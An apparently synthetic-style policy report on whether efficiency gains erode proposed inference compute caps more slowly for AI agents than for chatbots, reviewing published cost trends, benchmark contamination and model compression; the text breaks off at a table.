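# Do inference compute caps weaken more slowly for AI agents than for chatbots?

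## What an inference cap limits, and why efficiency gains weaken it

An inference cap is a proposed legal limit on how fast computers may perform the calculations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The idea comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy that works through hardware because chips are scarce and easy to count, while software is easy to copy across borders. Most existing compute rules concern training, the long computation that sets a model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the running of the finished model. It happens whenever a chatbot answers a question. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools so that it can act in steps, and its inference can go on for hours during a large programming job.

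Language models process text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Producing one token takes a very large number of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Limits on training usually set a total in FLOP, whereas an inference cap sets a rate in FLOP/s.

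A fixed inference cap permits more AI work each year as developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. The best-known measurements of this effect use exam questions and other short tests, but the cap's advocates worry most about agents that can pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. If efficiency improves more slowly for those agents than for chatbots, a cap stays effective for longer than these measurements suggest.

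### The proposals

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) makes the most detailed case for a cap. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are all three of highly capable, general and autonomous.

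In the eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes that countries hosting AI systems forbid any output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, training included, and any system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report systems above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. He very roughly equates the reporting rate with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000. He concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, but defends a compute cap as a backstop that inspectors can verify.

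The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists the thresholds in the plan's April 2025 edition as a prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s and a licence requirement above 10^17. Both are a tenth of Aguirre's figures, although the two plans have the same training limits. ControlAI does not see computing capacity itself as the danger. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the group, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres and ask for a prohibition on superintelligence instead.

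Other plans leave inference largely alone. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement with a strict training limit of 10^24 FLOP, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lets people keep using existing models, including those above the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list a rule in that draft for monitoring clusters above 16 H100s, but no speed limit.

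The argument for going further rests on a change in how developers improve their systems. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a shift from ever larger training runs towards more computation at the time of use. The European Union's AI Act singles out models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer who keeps training below that threshold can use ten times as much computation on each answer without crossing it.

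### Rated capacity and operations performed

A limit in FLOP/s can refer to either rated capacity or operations performed. Rated capacity is the manufacturer's specified top speed for each chip, summed over all the chips in a cluster. Operations performed are the calculations the chips actually carry out in a given period.

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre defines the rate using operations performed. It is the computation that goes into a system's next output, divided by the time since the previous output. For a model that runs steadily, he approximates the rate by the cluster's rated capacity, meaning its total speed.

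The approximation can be a long way out. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes as an example a company that serves Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, while using 15% of its hardware's capacity. To see how so much can stand idle, consider what a chip does for each new token. It reads the model's parameters from memory, and it does arithmetic with them. One reading serves every user in the batch, but each extra user adds arithmetic. For a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts, Erdil writes the time per token as

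time = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one occupies, B the bytes per second that the chip reads from memory, b the number of users in the batch and C the chip's rated FLOP/s. An H100 has a C of about 10^15 at 16-bit precision and a B of about 3.35 × 10^12. The two terms are then equal at about 300 users. With 30 users the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory and performs about a tenth of the operations in its rating.

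*How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) gives the general relation that tokens per second equal the operations performed per second divided by the operations per token. Rated capacity affects tokens per second only by limiting the operations performed per second.

Which efficiency gains weaken a cap depends on the quantity the law counts. If engineers raise that 15% utilisation to 60%, a company under a cap on rated capacity can serve four times as much text, but a company under a cap on operations performed can serve no more than before, because each token still uses as much of the allowance. Lower numerical precision has a similar effect. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts p to a quarter, so a chip that was waiting for memory can run up to four times as fast. This allows more output under a cap on rated capacity but not under a cap on operations, because the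 number of operations per token is unchanged.

Rated capacity also depends on the precision at which the manufacturer states it. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, a tenfold difference per chip. At equal precision the B200 is only two to three times as fast, so he presumably used its faster low-precision speed. A law that set a limit in FLOP/s without specifying a precision would leave that choice to whoever does the counting. American export controls on chips avoid the problem with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

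Rated capacity is still easier to police, since inspectors can count chips, while tracking operations performed requires meters. Aguirre would phase in the metering, from good-faith quarterly estimates to cryptographic proof of the total attached to each output. He also suggests using security hardware inside the chips to license computation in small increments.

His strict definition also treats chatbots and agents differently, because it counts every calculation that could have changed a given output. Two strangers' conversations on the same chip do not affect each other, so on a literal reading they belong to separate systems, each far below the cap, whereas a thousand agents that exchange messages form one system and their computation adds up. The cluster-wide approximation removes this difference by counting everything together. The arithmetic below uses that approximation and counts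 operations performed.

### From a cap to an amount of work

Erdil's formula for converting a cap into text includes a factor of 2 because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Only active parameters count because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^15 FLOP/s, about one H100 at full speed, yields at most 5,000 tokens a second. Long texts require more compute per token, so real output is lower.

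| Threshold (FLOP/s) | Proposal and rule | H100s | Power | Most tokens per second, 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | *A Narrow Path*: licence | 100 | 0.1 MW | 500,000 |
| 10^18 | Aguirre: reporting | 1,000 | 1 MW | 5 million |
| 10^19 | *A Narrow Path*: prohibition | 10,000 | 10 MW | 50 million |
| 10^20 | Aguirre: prohibition | 100,000 | 100 MW | 500 million |

The power figures are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the bottom row would allow ten million agents to work at once. So Aguirre's cap, at its starting value, would allow a very large workforce of today's agents. He writes that compute limits in general are unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless they are quite low.

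Tokens are a poor measure of what the cap allows, because a token of idle conversation uses as much compute as a token in the middle of a cyberattack. The useful measure is completed tasks, which fall into three kinds. A chat task is a short exchange or exam question that a model can complete in one or a few replies, such as explaining a clause in a tenancy agreement. A narrow task is one well-defined kind of job, such as sorting a hospital's incoming letters by department. A long-horizon agentic task involves many dependent steps with tools and would take a person hours or days, such as breaking into a company's network, moving through it and copying its customer database without setting off an alarm.

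Aguirre's own categories roughly match. He would relax the liability rules for narrow systems, which are limited to a fixed range of tasks, and for passive systems, which can do little multistep work unaided. His strictest rules apply to systems that combine capability, generality and autonomy, which could do many kinds of long-horizon work. He lists GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in autonomy. Measurements of systems like GPT-4 answering questions therefore cover a kind of system that his rules treat as less dangerous.

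The compute that one completed task requires has three ingredients:

compute per success = (2 × N × T) ÷ s

Here N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens in an attempt and s the share of attempts that succeed. Dividing by s counts the compute used by failed attempts. With the earlier model of 100 billion active parameters, a hypothetical chat answer of 500 tokens that is nearly always right takes about 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second at 10^15 FLOP/s. A hypothetical agent that processes two million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP per success, or a little over 13 minutes. Developers can lower the compute per success by shrinking N, shortening T or raising s, but they may not make the same progress on each for chatbots and agents.

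### The erosion rate

Let F(k, p, t) be the least compute that reaches result p on task kind k at time t, using the best methods available at that time. The erosion rate is then

F(k, p, t) ÷ F(k, p, t + 1 year)

or the factor by which the compute for a fixed result falls in a year. A rate of 1 means no change. The result p has to stay fixed, since a model that is cheaper and also worse has not shown any erosion at the old standard. The ratio also has no value until some system reaches p at all. That condition matters little for exam questions that models passed years ago. For long agentic tasks it can leave only a few months of history to measure.

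Suppose the compute needed per task falls 10-fold each year for chat and 4-fold for agents (these numbers are invented). After two years, the same cap would allow 100 times as much chat or 16 times as much agent work. To hold agent work at its original level, a regulator would need to cut the cap to a sixteenth. If the regulator used the chat rate instead, they would cut it to a hundredth, which would allow only about a sixth of the agent work that the original cap permitted.

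Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and adds that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a compute limit would not be useful "for very long". He suggests that an international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a limit on training, which an expert panel would meet regularly to revise. A cap may also speed up the efficiency gains that weaken it, since Aguirre expects companies that cannot build bigger systems to put their effort into making smaller ones better and more specialised.

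Lowering the cap makes it harder to enforce, and how much harder depends on the new level. A regulator must be able to find anyone who exceeds the cap, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. One satellite-image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has the same sort of rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

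The erosion rate determines how soon a falling cap reaches the limit of what satellites can detect. Suppose a regulator starts from Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s and lowers the cap just fast enough to hold the permitted work constant. The cap reaches that limit after one year at an erosion rate of 10, about 20 months at 4, and about two and a half years at 2.5. The prohibition in *A Narrow Path* starts at the limit, so any reduction would extend it to clusters that are hard to find by satellite. These periods don't account for other sources of information, such as whistleblowers and sales records, which may reveal smaller sites.

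Cheaper or faster chips let a smaller and less expensive site reach 10^20 operations per second, which makes a cap at that speed harder to enforce but doesn't change what that much computation can achieve. If the cap instead limits rated capacity, better hardware can weaken it, because a chip that spends less time waiting for memory does more work for the same rating. Agent workloads may gain more from such chips than chat does. Token prices reflect all of these changes as well as sellers' margins, so a fall in price doesn't measure how quickly the cap weakens.

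### Why the two rates might differ

This report tests the hypothesis that the compute needed for dangerous agent work falls more slowly than the compute needed for chat. The reasoning is that such work needs breadth, because an agent in an unfamiliar setting meets many kinds of problems; reliability, because one bad step can ruin everything after it; and coherence, because the agent must follow a plan over thousands of steps. Models that use less compute may lose these abilities first. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one a tenth of its size. In chat, the success rate s hardly changes, so the compute per success falls almost tenfold. On a long task, s might drop from 50% to 5%, and then the smaller model needs as much compute per success as the larger one did. If s drops to zero, the smaller model doesn't weaken the cap on that task, however high its exam scores.

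Efficiency gains could instead weaken a cap faster for agents than for chatbots. An agent's run includes wrong turns, abandoned attempts and repeated reading of the same files, all of which could be reduced. Better training, or a better scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions), might halve T and double s in a year without changing the model's size. Chat could hardly match that fourfold gain, since its answers were already short and mostly correct. If such gains came on top of the savings that agents share with chat, agents would erode a cap faster. Compounding errors would add to this effect, because a slightly better model can be much more likely to complete a task with many steps.

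The hypothesis assumes that the most dangerous uses are broad, long-horizon ones. Aguirre makes an exception for an AI system with expert knowledge of virology, which he would put in a higher risk tier even if it were narrow and passive. For that kind of danger, the relevant rate might be the one for narrow tasks.

Lowering the cap too slowly is worse for safety than lowering it too quickly. If the invented rates were swapped, the compute needed for each agent task would fall tenfold a year, but a regulator who trusted the hypothesis would lower the cap only fourfold a year. After two years, the compute per task would have fallen a hundredfold and the cap only sixteenfold, so the law would permit about six times as much agent work as it did when it took effect.

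## Read the published cost trends

Most AI companies publish their prices but keep the size of their models secret, so few outsiders can count the computation behind a leading model's answers. Almost all the evidence on how quickly inference becomes more efficient therefore consists of prices, and most of it comes from one method. A researcher picks a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a score on it, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year, which is an erosion rate measured in dollars instead of FLOP.

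Published rates range from less than 2 to 900. Much of that spread comes from choices about what to price and which scores to follow, so it is easy to mistake the effect of those choices for a real difference between the tasks when comparing a chat rate with an agent rate.

### Tokens or whole tests

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, published the widest range of estimates in March 2025. It tracked the price of matching older models on six benchmarks, mostly exams in science and general knowledge, over about three years. The price of answering PhD-level science questions as well as GPT-4 fell 40-fold a year. For other combinations of test and score, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls came from the final year of data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. None of the six tests required a model to work as an agent.

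Those were prices per million tokens, which are a good guide to the cost of an answer only if models write answers of similar length. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the length of that working varies widely. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, some of them agent tasks. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use, by a factor of up to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, yet it cost 38% more over the full set of tasks. On the same query, one model might write ten times as many thinking tokens as another, or take ten times as many turns with its tools. When the same model ran the same query more than once, the length of its thinking varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

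In *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in November 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoid this problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Their three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level; a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must repair bugs in real open-source programs. Only SWE-bench Verified requires an agent, and an experienced programmer could fix most of its bugs within an hour.

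For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). This transformation stretches the top of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in log price among models with equal scores. The main estimates use only the models that were the best buy of their day, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

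| Benchmark | Price fall per year, all best buys | 90% interval | Data points | Open-weight best buys only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science exam) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 | too few models | too few models |

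The estimated price falls most slowly on the agent benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, as the hypothesis predicts, but the interval ranges from a rise of almost half per year to a 32-fold fall per year. The costs on this benchmark are also the least certain. An agent rereads its history at every step, and sellers charge less for text that their systems have already processed and stored. Such text accounts for a significant part of the cost, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for it, so they applied current ones to the past.

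Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much better models became at a fixed price. On the science exam, record scores rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, which suggests that much of the apparent progress came from spending more on each question. The difference was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% in maths. At a constant budget, models kept up with the record-setters better in bug repair than in science questions, which counts against the hypothesis. The paper offers reinforcement learning as a possible reason. Rewarding a model for success on practice tasks can make it more able without making it more expensive to run. The evidence is thin, since the SWE-bench figure is based on five record-setting models and 13 price points.

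Cost trends on two tests of the same subject can differ more than the trends for chat and agents do here. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, estimates the cost of getting a correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues report from its results that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on problems from the 2024 AIME, though both are chat tasks. If one agent benchmark got cheaper three or four times more slowly than one exam, that difference would be well within the gap between these two maths tests.

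### Coding with feedback

Two coding benchmarks are closer to agent work than the exams are. WeirdML gives a model an unusual machine-learning problem, runs its code, and returns the result so that the model can improve the code over a few rounds. Aider Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages and allows a second attempt after a failure. The cost of a given score on WeirdML has halved about every two months, or fallen 64-fold in a year, which is several times faster than any of the yearly rates in the table above. Models on these benchmarks must act, read the result and correct their mistakes, so if feedback and iteration slowed efficiency gains, the slowdown should have appeared here.

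The Aider Polyglot figures depend heavily on the method used to fit the trend line. An ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter as error in the cost, gives a halving time of 2.43 months, or a 31-fold fall per year. Treating all the scatter as error in the date gives 1.03 months, or about 3,200-fold per year, and a compromise between the two gives 1.41 months, or about 370-fold. The ratio of the shortest halving time to the longest implies that time explains less than half of the variation in log cost. The data also cover a short period and leave out many small, cheap models that might have reached the lower scores for less.

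These results weaken the hypothesis for tasks with a few steps, but they don't test it for tasks with thousands. The WeirdML figures also measure the price decline for each score from the day a model first reached it, and prices fall fastest just after that day.

### The plunging price of thought

The fullest study of prices at fixed performance is *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI and published in September 2026. It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. That leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. The study covers five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. For each score, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach it, whether by switching models, changing how long the model reasons or limiting the tokens it may use.

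Roodman and Bye (2026) illustrate the trend with two OpenAI models in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is roughly 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold a year.

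The rate varied by subject. In maths, prices fell 50% to 52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year. In games, they fell 39% to 43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year. The rate also varied over time. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Estimates of the trend on that benchmark therefore depend heavily on the period they cover.

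The slower fall in games doesn't show that efficiency gains are smaller when a model has to plan over many moves, because the game tasks appear to ask for only one move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess program Stockfish. The model reads a position and names a move. No opponent replies, and the model never faces a position that results from its own earlier move. Epoch AI calls it a "lite" version of more involved video-game tests. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, which is probably the study's other game benchmark, has the same design, with 100 positions presented as text and a single best move for each. Epoch AI keeps the identity of the game secret so that developers can't prepare for it. The model works within a minimal scaffold but still gives only one move, so both benchmarks are chat tasks under the definitions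 used here.

The study behind the best-known erosion rate therefore contains almost no agent work. A regulator can't use 13 as the rate for agents, or use the gap between maths and games to estimate how much slower that rate might be.

Another estimate from 2026 is based on cost per task instead of cost per token. Benjamin Dichter calculated in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was getting faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes their prices, measured the task costs he used. His figure is more than twice the 13-fold average, but it covers a single year and, like the 13-fold figure, is based on benchmark performance.

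### The age of a milestone

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches that score. Roodman and Bye put the initial fall at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that a company with the only model at some level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it.

This pattern can create an apparent difference between chat and agents where none exists. Suppose the costs of both kinds of task followed the same curve. A researcher in 2026 compares an exam score that models first reached in 2024 with an agent benchmark score that they first reached in 2026. The cost of reaching the exam score is falling 4.7-fold a year, and the cost of reaching the agent score is falling 75-fold. The researcher concludes that agents erode a cap 16 times as fast as chatbots, but the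 rates differ only because one milestone is older than the other.

The error can also make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. Epoch AI's 40-fold figure for GPT-4's level on science questions dates from a time when models had reached that level fairly recently. If that figure were compared with the current price trend for an agent score that models first reached two years ago, caps would seem to weaken much faster for chatbots than for agents.

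Age probably explains part of another result. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models into bands by their score on GPQA Diamond and fitted a separate trend for each band. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. They suggest that developers may have used different methods to make the stronger models cheaper, such as distillation (training a small model on a large one's output). But models reached the high scores last, so the high bands are also the youngest, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations with these data.

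A fair comparison would follow chat and agent scores over the same number of months after a model first reached each of them. Even then, the starting price could mislead, because the first model to reach a score may do so very wastefully. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task on a set of visual puzzles in late 2024 to get a record result, and that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If developers spend more lavishly on agent records than on exam records, agent costs will start higher and fall further in the first year. A researcher could check for this by measuring from a few months after the record and seeing whether the answer changes.

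For a regulator, the early rate may matter more than the average. Governments would worry most about a dangerous ability that has only just become possible, when the price of using it would be falling at close to its fastest rate. If the quarterly fall slows evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, the price falls roughly 300-fold in total, compared with 169-fold at a steady rate of 13-fold a year. But some of the early fall comes from the seller's premium shrinking, which doesn't reduce the compute that the task needs.

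### The price of the whole market

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute reached a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). He wanted a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, covering the whole market and not only its cheapest models. The simplest index follows each model's own list price from month to month. It fell only 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7% a year, between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better model at a similar price instead, and this index doesn't capture that improvement.

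To include it, Zhu fitted what economists call a hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality. He combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores, and used the scores to place every model on a single scale of capability. The regression is

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The coefficient β is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability. The month effects show how the price of a model of constant capability changes over time. They fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (e^0.51). Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall is 2.6 in logs, about five times as fast.

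Several differences contribute to the gap. Zhu measured list prices per token and weighted all models equally, including expensive ones that a thrifty buyer would avoid. His period may also be unusual, or it may show how prices normally move. The index fell in a few jumps in 2025, when cheap, strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, and did not fall between January and July 2026. He also tracked a measure closer to Epoch AI's, the lowest price among models above the 75th percentile of capability at the start of the period. That price fell 2.3-fold a year (0.84 in natural log units). It is still a price per token, so it leaves out any reduction in the number of tokens that a task needs.

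Zhu then tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's list price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index gave changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 a year. All the intervals include zero, so the index doesn't show whether the price rose or fell, and he withdrew a per-task result he had reported in the paper's first version.

The token counts are the main problem. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. Two-thirds of his per-task observations therefore rest on a later measurement, and the series can't show any change in how many tokens a given model uses. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data. As Zhu says, it can't test the 13-fold result. His finding shows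 only that one set of public records can't answer whether completed work is getting cheaper, not that it isn't.

The paper contains little agent work. Its capability scale draws on 64 benchmarks, and only two of them, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are meant to reproduce paid professional jobs. Of the 782 models, Zhu had GDPval scores for only 11 and Remote Labor Index scores for only 12.

### Leaked test questions

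Cost trends at "equal performance" are reliable only if a score reflects the same ability from year to year. That stops being true when test questions leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. A small, cheap model trained on the questions can match the score of a large model that was not. The price of reaching that score then falls, even though the price of the ability may not have changed.

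Zhu checked for contamination, which would occur if newer models had trained on benchmark questions. His capability scale relies on ten benchmarks, which he calls anchors, that put older and newer models on one scale because both have taken them. If newer models had trained on an anchor's questions, they would do better on it than their results elsewhere predict. He therefore grouped models by release year and tested whether each anchor was unexpectedly easy or hard for some years' models, after allowing for overall capability. Six of the nine anchors he could test this way failed. This pattern fits contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

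When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks and rebuilt the scale, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But the measured rate of price decline shrank under all three of his methods for handling errors in the capability estimates. It went from 0.51 to 0.34 a year under the method he had chosen in advance, from 0.75 to 0.35 under the second, and from 0.89 to 0.38 under the third. The first of these reductions is small enough that it could be due to chance.

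Excluding the six suspect benchmarks changed the trend but not the ranking, because a price index uses the distances between models as well as their order. Under the third method, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 units over the 18 months with or without those benchmarks. But excluding them lowered β, the price of one unit, from about 1.00 to 0.48. The index counts the gain in capability multiplied by β as a saving. With all ten anchors, that is about 1.00 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 years, or 1.0 a year, and without the six it is about half as much. Average list prices rose slightly over the period, which reduces both figures a little.

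Contamination can distort the comparison between chat and agents because exam questions have circulated on the internet for years, while many agent benchmarks are new. If leaks have made the exams easier for small models, the price of chat performance will seem to fall faster than it does, and the price of agent performance will seem to fall more slowly by comparison. The hypothesis would then seem true for a reason unrelated to agents. Epoch AI's game puzzles got cheaper to solve more slowly than its maths tests. This might be a sign of the same effect, since Epoch AI generated the chess positions itself and published them nowhere else. It isn't strong evidence, because most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished too. Agent benchmarks can also leak, and SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from public programs whose repairs anyone can read.

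Developers can also inflate scores without any leak, by training small models on the kinds of task that benchmarks reward. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises the possibility that this explains part of the rapid fall in costs, because heavily distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also suggests that models below some number of parameters may be too small for strong general agentic ability, which would support the hypothesis that caps weaken more slowly for agents. Even with these caveats, it describes a 5- to 10-fold fall per year as very fast. A careful comparison would use new or secret questions for both kinds of task, since comparing clean agent tests with leaked exams would measure the effect of the leak rather than a difference between the tasks.

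### How the published rates compare

The cost trends in the table below show no clear pattern by amount of agent work. The studies also cover different years, score levels and kinds of price, so even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret.

| Source | Tasks | What was priced | Price fall per year | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Six benchmarks, mostly exams | A million tokens | 9- to 900-fold | None |
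| *Cost-of-Pass* | Two sets of maths problems | A correct answer | 3.2- and 24.5-fold | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Science, maths, bug repair | A whole test | 4.7- to 11.7-fold | One test of three |
| WeirdML | Machine-learning code | A given score | About 64-fold | A few rounds of feedback |
| Roodman and Bye | Maths, science, games | A question | 13-fold | Almost none |
| Zhu | Text and code, 64 benchmarks | A million tokens | 1.7-fold | Very little |

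### From price to compute

A cap limits computation, so a regulator has to separate the fall in compute from everything else that lowers a price. The price of a task is the product of three things:

price per task = FLOP per task × cost per FLOP × markup

For a cap on operations, the erosion rate should include only the change in FLOP per task. The cost per FLOP falls as chips get cheaper, as companies keep them busier, and as chip designs suit the work better. That last change may help agents in particular. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The markup falls when competitors arrive, and it can be less than one if a company sells below cost to win customers. Discounts for large customers and for reused text put actual prices below the list prices that most studies record. If those discounts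 have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than the studies show. To get from a price trend to a compute trend, one has to use the prices customers actually pay and divide out the yearly falls in the markup and in the cost per FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues made a rough version of this correction. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so sellers of these models compete hard and can't charge much above cost. The researchers therefore treated the price trend for open-weight models as having most of the change in markup removed. In maths, this cut the yearly fall in price from 11.7-fold to 4.7-fold. They then divided out an assumed 30% yearly drop in hardware costs for a given performance, which left a 3.3-fold fall. On the science exam, the same steps cut the fall from 5.3-fold to 4.6-fold and then to 3.2-fold. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* has similar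 evidence from a test of general knowledge. On that test, open-licence prices fell more slowly than prices overall, and at much the same pace for weak and strong models.

The best available estimate of the yearly efficiency gain in short tasks, excluding the effects of competition and cheaper chips, is therefore about 3-fold. This may be too high for a cap on operations performed, because it includes any gains from busier chips and lower numerical precision, which weaken only a cap on rated capacity.

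The correction greatly changes how long a cap lasts. If a regulator lowers Aguirre's cap just fast enough to hold the permitted work constant, the cap reaches the limit of satellite detection after about 11 months at 13-fold a year, and after a little over two years at 3-fold. Neither rate is for agents. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't make the markup correction for SWE-bench Verified, the one agent benchmark in their study, because Epoch AI had tested hardly any open-weight models on it.

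## Test compressed and smaller models on agent work

A price trend can't show whether a cheap model has the same agent skills as the expensive one it replaces. A more direct test is to compress a model and give both versions the same chat questions and agent tasks. If the compressed version scores as well on the chat questions but completes fewer long agent tasks, compression weakens a cap less for agents than for chatbots. Researchers have run parts of this test since 2025, mostly on small open-weight models and fairly short tasks.

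### What each method saves

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. The software takes a small group of parameters, often 32 or 128, and finds the lowest and highest values in it. It divides the range between them into equal steps and replaces each parameter with the number of the nearest step:

step size = (highest − lowest) ÷ (2^n − 1)

stored number = (parameter − lowest) ÷ step size, rounded

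where n is the number of bits. Suppose a group runs from −0.75 to 0.75. At 4 bits there are 15 steps of 0.1, so the software stores a parameter of 0.23 as step 10, which the chip reads back as 0.25. The error is never more than half a step, or 0.05. At 8 bits it is at most 0.003, and at 2 bits it can reach 0.25. Two common methods limit the damage. GPTQ rounds parameters in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. AWQ runs sample text through the model and protects the parameters that matter most for that text.

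Pruning sets parameters to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest ones. Wanda also takes into account how strong a signal each parameter usually receives, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining parameters to make up for the missing ones. Zeros save computation only if the chip skips them. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern called 2:4 (two zeros in every four parameters), but they generally don't skip zeros scattered at random. Engineers can also remove whole neurons or layers, which leaves a smaller ordinary model and saves computation on any chip.

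Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce a large "teacher" model's answers, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student has fewer parameters, so it needs less memory and arithmetic, but it learns only what the teacher's outputs cover.

The table applies Erdil's formula from the first section to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100.

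| Version | Memory for parameters | Time to read them once | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62 GB | 18.5 ms | 62 billion |
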